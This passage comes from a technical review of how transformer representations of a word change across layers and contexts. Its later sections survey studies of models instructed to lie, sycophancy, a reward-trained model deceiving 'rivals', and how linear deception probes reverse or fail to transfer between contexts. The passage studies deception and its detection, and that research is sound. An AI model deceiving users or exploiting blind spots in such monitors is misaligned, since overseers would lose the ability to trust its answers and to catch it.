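Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that such a vector must make a text look compressed. Let M be the squared length of the start marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the most squared length that any single direction can account for. The start marker's own direction accounts for all of M and for some fraction α of R, so

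σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Suppose the start marker's vector has length 1,000, and the text's 99 other tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to it. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 99 and α is 0, so one direction accounts for 99.99% of the total.

The compression also disappears for reasons mostly unrelated to context. From about the midpoint of the network, the other tokens' vectors get longer, and the start marker's vector goes from over a thousand times their length to less than ten times. So a text can look compressed in the middle layers and spread out again in the late ones even if the angles between its ordinary tokens' vectors never change.

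In the middle layers, many attention heads put most of their weight on the start marker, which adds almost nothing to their output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that this limits how much information mixes between tokens. If they are right, less new context reaches "bank" in those layers than in the early ones.

When a token itself has massive activations, they have a large effect on the cosine distance between its occurrences. Suppose two occurrences have vectors of 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1, that agree no more than chance. Their cosine distance is about 1. Replacing the first number in both vectors with 1,000 lowers the cosine distance to 0.004 but hardly changes the Euclidean distance. Judged by cosine distance, the two occurrences seem to have converged, although their other 4,095 numbers differ as much as before.

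The similarity is partly real. Normalising these two vectors shrinks the other 4,095 numbers about sixteenfold, so the next layer receives two similar inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that normalisation makes the representations of such tokens nearly constant, so the model can use them almost like fixed parameters. "Bank" in the middle of a sentence should rarely be affected. A full stop or the first word of a text might be, so anyone comparing those should check the vectors' lengths before reporting convergence.

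### When repeated layers shrink a difference

The cleanest theory of contraction concerns networks much simpler than transformers. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied wide networks in which each layer applies a nonlinear function φ, multiplies by a matrix of random weights and adds random constants called biases. They derived a formula for how the correlation c between two inputs' vectors changes from one layer to the next.

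A correlation of 1 stays at 1, since identical vectors remain identical. For two vectors that are nearly identical, what matters is the slope of the formula at that point:

χ₁ = σw² · average of [φ′(√q* · z)]²

where σw² sets the variance of the weights, q* is the average squared input to a neuron once it has settled, and the average is over a standard normal variable z. A small squared distance between two vectors is multiplied by χ₁ at each layer. With χ₁ = 0.9, it falls to 12% of its original size after twenty layers. With χ₁ = 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. Poole and colleagues call the first case ordered and the second chaotic.

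Even in the chaotic case, the same layers can push some pairs apart and pull others together. The correlation settles at some value below 1, so very similar inputs separate while very different ones can become more alike.

But repeating this one operation cannot produce divergence followed by reconvergence. If φ is increasing, a pair that is more correlated than another at one layer is always more correlated at the next. Once the lengths have settled, a pair's correlation can therefore only keep rising or keep falling towards its final value. Two occurrences of "bank" would never separate in these networks, because they start out identical and there is no attention to bring in context.

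A rough extension of the theory shows how a rise and fall could come about. Let D be the squared distance between the two occurrences and s the new difference that attention adds at each layer:

D(l) = χ · D(l−1) + s(l)

Suppose s is 1 for ten layers and 0 for the next ten. With χ = 0.9, D rises to 6.5 and then falls to 2.3. With χ = 1.1, it rises to 16 and then to 41. Layers that shrink differences would therefore make the representations converge again as soon as attention stopped adding much context. This calculation assumes that each new difference is at right angles to the existing ones, and that a layer scales every difference by the same factor. The second assumption is wrong for trained models, as the experiments below show.

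### Why attention theorems are about one text

Attention does pull vectors together in theory, but the vectors belong to different tokens in the same text. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a prompt as n particles on a sphere and depth as continuous time. In the simplest version, each token moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = P[ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) ]

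The fraction is an attention-weighted average of all the tokens, and β sets how strongly attention weights similar tokens over dissimilar ones. P removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere. Each token moves towards the others, most strongly towards those it already resembles.

In three or more dimensions, all the tokens end up at a single point from almost any starting position, though this can take extremely long when β is large. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) describes a similar model with very many tokens and dimensions, in which families of clustered arrangements are stable, so the clusters can last.

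When tokens within each text converge, they can make the same token diverge between texts. Suppose one text contains only "bank" and "river" and another contains only "bank" and "cashier". On a circle, "bank" starts at 0°, "river" at 60° and "cashier" at −60°. If each pair meets in the middle, "bank" ends up at 30° in the first text and −30° in the second. The two occurrences of "bank" started at the same point and are now 60° apart because each moved toward a different neighbor.

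The theorems also describe a much simplified transformer. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices leave their inputs unchanged, there is one attention head and no MLP, and every token can attend to every other, as in a masked language model. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of system, shows that tokens can gather at the corners of a polytope (a many-sided solid) instead of at a single point.

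A test on real models suggests that training works against collapse. *Part 1*, the first post in a LessWrong series, counts the pairs of tokens within a text whose cosine similarity is above 0.9. In ALBERT with random weights, every pair was above that threshold by about the third layer. In the trained ALBERT-base, almost none were at its normal depth of 12 layers. In GPT-2 Small, up to 97% of pairs were above the threshold, but this may reflect what all tokens share in that model rather than anything attention did within the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between random tokens in its last layer.

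### A common route that gets wider

Trained models can both pull contexts together and spread them apart. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and tracked the representation of each piece's last token through the layers of GPT-2 Medium. The trajectories formed a tight bundle around a common path. With random weights instead of trained ones, the trajectories were straight and nearly parallel.

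The bundle of vectors gets wider with depth. Sarfati and colleagues predicted each vector's position at a later layer by rotating and stretching the whole bundle, then measured how far the prediction was from the true position. The variance of this error grew by about 20% per layer in GPT-2 and 31% in Llama 2 7B. Some of this growth is a change of scale, because hidden states also get longer with depth. The error at a given layer did not depend on how many layers earlier the prediction started, which suggests that the method captures the shape of the bundle better than the path of any single text through the layers.

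Following a similar path through the layers is weak evidence that the model treats two texts alike. Strings of random tokens took a path close to that of real sentences, but a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart at every layer. The common path is the component that all hidden states share, and contexts differ in how their hidden states deviate from it.

### Moving a vector and watching it return

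An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. If the layers of a trained model had attractors, small differences between contexts might disappear as two vectors settled into the same one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B. They

1. found the two main directions in which hidden states vary across texts and layers, which define a plane;
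2. ran the model on the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.";
3. at a chosen layer, replaced the last token's vector with one from a grid of points on the plane;
4. compared its path through the following layers with the original one.

Vectors recovered best when displaced at layers 7, 15 or 23, and poorly when displaced at layer 0 or at layer 31, after which almost no computation remains. But in a shorter conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the starting state at layers 0 and 7, and say that vectors displaced at later layers did not return to their original positions. The two versions agree on layer 7 but conflict on layer 0 and the middle layers after 7, so they don't establish where recovery happens.

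"Recovery" also has a limited meaning here, because Fernando and Guitchounts rebuilt each displaced vector from only its two coordinates and the overall average, discarding everything else in the original. The path on the plane can therefore return to normal while the rest of the vector does not. They caution that such jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest swapping in activations from other texts instead.

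### Flat regions with steep edges

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used vectors from real texts. They took the last token's hidden states A and B from two prompts after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. They then measured how far the result at the last layer had moved from the original. For prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", while similar prompts share one.

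In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. Models with random weights showed almost no jump. The pattern appeared in most of the model families tested, but not in Gemma. So a trained layer doesn't stretch all differences by the same factor, because the later layers shrink a small difference within a region and enlarge one that crosses the region's edge.

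The evidence for similar prompts sharing a region is weaker. Janiak and colleagues divided each curve by its own final value, so a steady slope could reflect a tiny or a large change in output. Their examples also changed the last word rather than the text before it, so they did not compare the same word in two contexts.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested which small differences survive through the layers. In six models of up to 9 billion parameters, they rotated the last token's vector at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect in any direction, but rotations in directions that represent a single concept had more effect than those in random directions or mixtures of two concepts.

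An exponent p summarises the second comparison, in which the two directions are scaled to be equally potent. If p is 2, a mixture of the two has to be as large as either one alone to produce a given effect. If p is higher, the mixture has to be larger. Directions taken from pairs of contrasting sentences had a median p of 2.30, and random directions had 2.02. At 2.30, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger. The effect is consistent across models but small, and the imperfect choice of directions may make it look smaller than it is.

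One of these contrasts comes from sentence pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Both sentences end in "home", so the direction is an average difference between vectors for the same word in two contexts. The later layers damp such a difference less than they damp a random one of the same size.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim read this as a sign that models correct errors while preserving meaningful features. They also suggest that models may have learned to be robust, with broad basins of attraction, or that real hidden states may lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface and the layers may return vectors that have left it.

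### Recovery is not merging

The last explanation shows why none of these experiments demonstrates that contexts merge. A random push takes a vector off the surface where real hidden states lie, and the layers may bring it back. The vectors for "bank" beside a river and "bank" on a high street are both already on that surface, so there is no reason to expect the same correction to move them closer together.

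When researchers displace one token's vector, the hidden states at all the other positions stay as they were, so attention can copy the lost context back from them. If "bank" follows "fisherman", for example, its disturbed vector can pick up the fishing cue again at the next layer. When "bank" appears in two real texts, the same mechanism keeps its two vectors apart, because attention keeps drawing on "fisherman" in one text and "cashier" in the other.

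Scott and colleagues' patching experiment is closer to what Fernando and Guitchounts propose, since it swapped real vectors between two uses of the same word. The early swaps had a weak effect, perhaps because the remaining layers could draw on the original context again. But the middle-layer swaps mostly carried the prediction over, so the model did not restore the original state. This is hard to reconcile with a strong attractor shared by both uses of the word.

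A more direct test would apply Janiak and colleagues' method to the same word in two contexts, moving step by step from one vector to the other at each layer. If the output barely changed in absolute terms along the whole path, the later layers would be treating the two contexts as the same. A jump in the output would show that those layers still distinguish the contexts, even where the cosine distance between the vectors has fallen.

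## When instructions or examples change what a token is used for

Some contexts change what the model has to do with a word without changing the word's dictionary meaning. "Apple" still means a fruit in a list of words that follows a hidden rule, but the model has to infer which words can come next. A factual statement also means the same thing whether the model is instructed to judge it honestly or to lie about it. Such changes in context can alter hidden states so much that a linear probe trained in one context gives reversed answers in another.

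### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a list of words by walking randomly between horizontal and vertical neighbours, then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

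They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions of greatest variation. At layer 26 of 32, the plot increasingly resembled the grid as the list grew from 200 to 1,400 words. Earlier layers kept more of the words' usual relationships. In a second task, with ten fruits and vegetables arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

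To measure the effect without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. At layers 18 and 30 it fell as the list grew, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly. It would also be low if all the words had nearly the same vector, but standardising the vectors first gave similar, though noisier, results.

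Attention could produce part of this pattern just by mixing the previous word's vector into each word's, because the word before "apple" in a random walk is always one of its neighbours. Suppose that words on a ring start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and attention adds the previous word's vector to each. Averaged over many occurrences, neighbours would then have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart 0.17, and all other pairs 0. But this mixing would have the same effect after 200 words as after 1,400, so it cannot explain why the grid becomes clearer. The model must also be using earlier parts of the list.

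To test whether the model uses this structure, they changed the last word's hidden state to match the average for another word, but only along the first two components. On the ring, the top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change and 17% with a random vector. On the grid, the figures were 57%, 17% and 16%. Including a third component raised the success rates to 77% on the ring and 68% on the grid. The plotted directions therefore affect the predictions but do not fully determine them.

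The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. When the days of the week were placed on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components at layer 21 still showed the calendar order, and the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions still followed the shuffled order. A plot of only the first two components would not have shown this new order.

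### Movement and rotation

Studies of true and false statements compare directions instead of individual hidden states. The direction at each layer is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. The angle between the directions from two contexts is the arccosine of their cosine similarity, as it is for two hidden states. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction, so the angle between two probes can be measured the same way.

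How far individual vectors move does not determine whether this direction turns. In the invented example below, a probe trained on the honest prompt uses the first number as its score and labels a statement true if the score is above 0. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

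| Context | True statement | False statement | Distance each vector moved | Angle | AUROC | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | – | – | 1 | 100% |
| Shift across the direction | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 5 | 0° | 1 | 100% |
| Shift along the direction | (6, 0) | (4, 0) | 5 | 0° | 1 | 50% |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1.4 | 90° | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half turn | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 180° | 0 | 0% |

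The distance between two occurrences of a token therefore does not reliably predict whether a probe will work on both. The shift along the direction can also make the probe's threshold wrong, so the probe can rank every statement correctly and still mislabel half of them.

### The same statements under an instruction to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. To measure how the prompts shifted the models' hidden states, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, and averaged the features over all the statements for each prompt. For statements about cities, Llama's averages under truthful and deceptive prompts moved apart most sharply around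 layers 10–15, while those under truthful and neutral prompts stayed closer together. Each average includes both true and false statements, so these results do not show whether the direction separating true from false statements also changed.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured rotation in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, reporting mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared an honest prompt with 156 prompts that told the model to give false answers. In the earliest layers, hidden states under the two kinds of prompt largely overlapped. The hidden states of true and false statements then separated, in nearly the same direction under both kinds of prompt. From about layer 9, the directions for the honest and lying prompts rotated apart until they were nearly opposite. The pattern was noisier in OLMo, which less reliably followed the instruction to lie.

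The same analysis covers three other tasks. In the visual-perspective task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Alice's or Bob's point of view. Here the direction separates left from right. In the sycophancy task, the user states a wrong opinion and the prompt tells the model to agree. The hallucination task compares questions the model reliably gets right with ones it reliably gets wrong, and serves as a negative control.

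Yang and colleagues measured the rotation as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, a drop of 1.447 must end at −0.447 or lower, an angle of at least about 117°. They calculated p-values by repeating the calculation with shuffled labels.

| Task | Average drop in cosine | Late angle implied by the average drop | p |
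|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | at least 117° | < 0.0001 |
| Visual perspective | 1.402 | at least 114° | < 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | at least 99° | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | at least 83° | 0.0003 |

The paper concludes that the direction rotates in sycophancy but not in hallucination. Its significance test suggests the opposite, because only the sycophancy result is indistinguishable from shuffled labels. The summary measure is also the same for a fall from 1 to 0.12 as for one from 0 to −0.88, although only the first starts from a shared direction. The evidence for rotation is therefore good for lying and visual perspective, but unclear for the other two tasks.

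Some late reversal is expected even in the first two. The main analysis kept only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so a true statement led to the answer "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the lying one. If the vectors come from just before the answer, where late layers mostly hold the prediction, the direction from false to true statements should reverse between the prompts in those layers. The parallel directions in earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that the model first separates true from false the same way under both prompts.

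In a patching experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads during honest runs with the same heads' average outputs from lying runs. Patching a few heads, mostly in layers 13–15, shifted the answers. Patching the most influential ones together also made the direction rotate, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They infer that rotation and lying share a cause, not that one produces the other. However, the rotation starts around layer 9, so heads in layers 13–15 can't explain its onset.

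Single runs also began to diverge around layer 9. Each run's trajectory consists of the hidden state's position at every layer along three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying, and successful versus failed lies. A classifier using these trajectories distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Its accuracy was 77% on lying prompts that were not in its training data.

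They also tested prompts that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as a salesperson's commission. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie was 68% accurate on these prompts, compared with 82% for one trained on the new setting. The classifier trained on the new setting was 76% accurate on explicit instructions. These figures partly reflect how easily honest prompts can be distinguished from lying ones. Accuracy at separating successful lies from failed ones alone would better measure how well a trajectory predicts behaviour.

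### Adding evidence without reversing the answer

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found almost the opposite curve when they added information to a prompt. They asked four models to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before the false response from the hidden state before the true response. They then measured the angle between the difference they got with the passage and the one they got without it.

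The average angle was close to 90° in early layers and fell sharply to a minimum above zero in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it fell between about layer 9 and about layer 15. The two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, reached their minimum at layers 20–25. After that, the angle stayed roughly level for most datasets, but it rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for political fact-checks and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

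In the same Llama model, the directions diverge from about layer 9 in one study and converge from about layer 9 in the other. The early-layer results may differ because the studies average differently. Adarsh and colleagues calculate a separate direction for each statement. Before a layer holds much relevant information, these directions are mostly noise, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Yang and colleagues average over many statements first, which removes much of the noise. The late-layer results probably differ because an instruction to lie reverses the model's answers, whereas here each prompt specifies the response, so the passage doesn't change it.

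The angle in *How Context Shapes Truth* also probably does not measure truth. For a true statement, the calculation subtracts the "refute" vector from the "support" vector, and for a false statement it does the reverse. A wrong truth label would flip the sign of the result both with and without the passage, so the angle would be the same even if every label were wrong. The study measures how a passage affects the difference between an instruction to support a statement and one to refute it. That difference takes a similar form across contexts in the middle layers, which is a useful finding but little evidence of how the model represents truth.

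### Why a probe can give reversed answers

When a direction rotates, a probe trained in one context can fail in another even if the hidden state still contains the information. Suppose the hidden state at some layer is a pair of numbers, where the first reflects the answer the model should give and the second reflects the truth. Under an honest prompt, a true statement has the vector (3, 1) and a false one has (−3, −1). Under a lying prompt, a true statement has (−3, 1) and a false one has (3, −1). The directions from false to true are (6, 2) and (−6, 2), which are 143° apart. A probe trained only on the honest prompt would give most weight to the first number, so it would get every statement wrong under the lying prompt. A probe trained on both prompts would rely on the second number, which is positive for true statements and negative for false ones in both contexts.

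*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this in a game. The prompt contains a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training data from ally trials alone cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. For a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the required answer is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the truth. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe cannot rely on a fixed output letter.

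In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always answered rivals falsely after reward training, a probe trained on allies recovered the true bit in earlier layers. Its AUROC with rivals began to fall partway through the network and averaged 0.006 at the last layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there, but they had twice as much training data, so the comparison does not show how much mixing the contexts helped. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

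When instructed Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both contexts performed at chance up to layer 16 and scored 1.000 by layer 24. This result makes simple copying a less likely explanation. However, when the test was repeated, the model deceived rivals only about half the time.

Training a probe on honest contexts doesn't always lead to reversal. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, an ally-trained probe had last-layer AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Refitting the probe for each prompt can also create differences that a fixed probe does not show. For one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that prompt scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained on another prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were 100% accurate with allies.

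Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their three prompts, so their probes don't show that a single plane in the middle layers predicts the model's answer under all three. They argue that one does, and that the factual information must therefore survive. Showing that one plane works for all three would require training a probe on one prompt and testing it on the others.

### Transfer measured layer by layer

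Whether a probe works in a new context can depend heavily on the layer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested probes for deception that a prompt requested and for deception that arose without a request. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| Training data → test data | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, response → instructed, response | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
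| Instructed, prompt → spontaneous, response | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred well at every layer, and best from layer 30. Those trained on instructed deception were at chance in layers 20 and 25 but fairly accurate by layer 35. The instructed-deception probes also had to transfer from tokens in the prompt to tokens in the response, so their failure in the earlier layers may come from the change of position rather than the change of context.

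A probe can also seem not to transfer to new data because it is used at the wrong layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) checks for this by testing the probe at the layer that was best for its training data, applying the same weights at the layer that is best for the new data, and retraining on the old data at that second layer. If only retraining restores accuracy, the information transfers but the original weights do not fit the new layer.

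Successful transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the lowest at the last layer. Only the topic changed, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned surface features shared by both sets of answers. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the model gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe scored these the same as successful lies, so it was detecting the deceptive prompt rather than a false answer.

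Training a probe on more than one context is not a complete solution, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They compared the same token in different contexts by reading the hidden state at "Yes" or "No" after a question. They trained a probe to identify factual answers to general questions, asked both on their own and after a prompt announcing "opposite day", when every answer should be false. Including both contexts should have stopped the probe from learning only which answer the model was expected to give.

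They then replayed a conversation in which a model made spiritual claims about chakras. The probe still ranked answers to general questions mostly correctly, but its ranking reversed on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on those questions also fell from 78% to 0%. The reversal began around layers 24–26, where factual answers first became reliably readable, and continued through the later layers, so choosing another layer would not have avoided it. The change was much weaker after science-fiction stories, which suggests that the role a model plays in a conversation matters more than whether the conversation contains false claims.

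Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to change the output. They used a direction fitted just before the answer. Adding it made "Yes" more likely when a question was asked on its own or after a conversation about the model's consciousness, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation.
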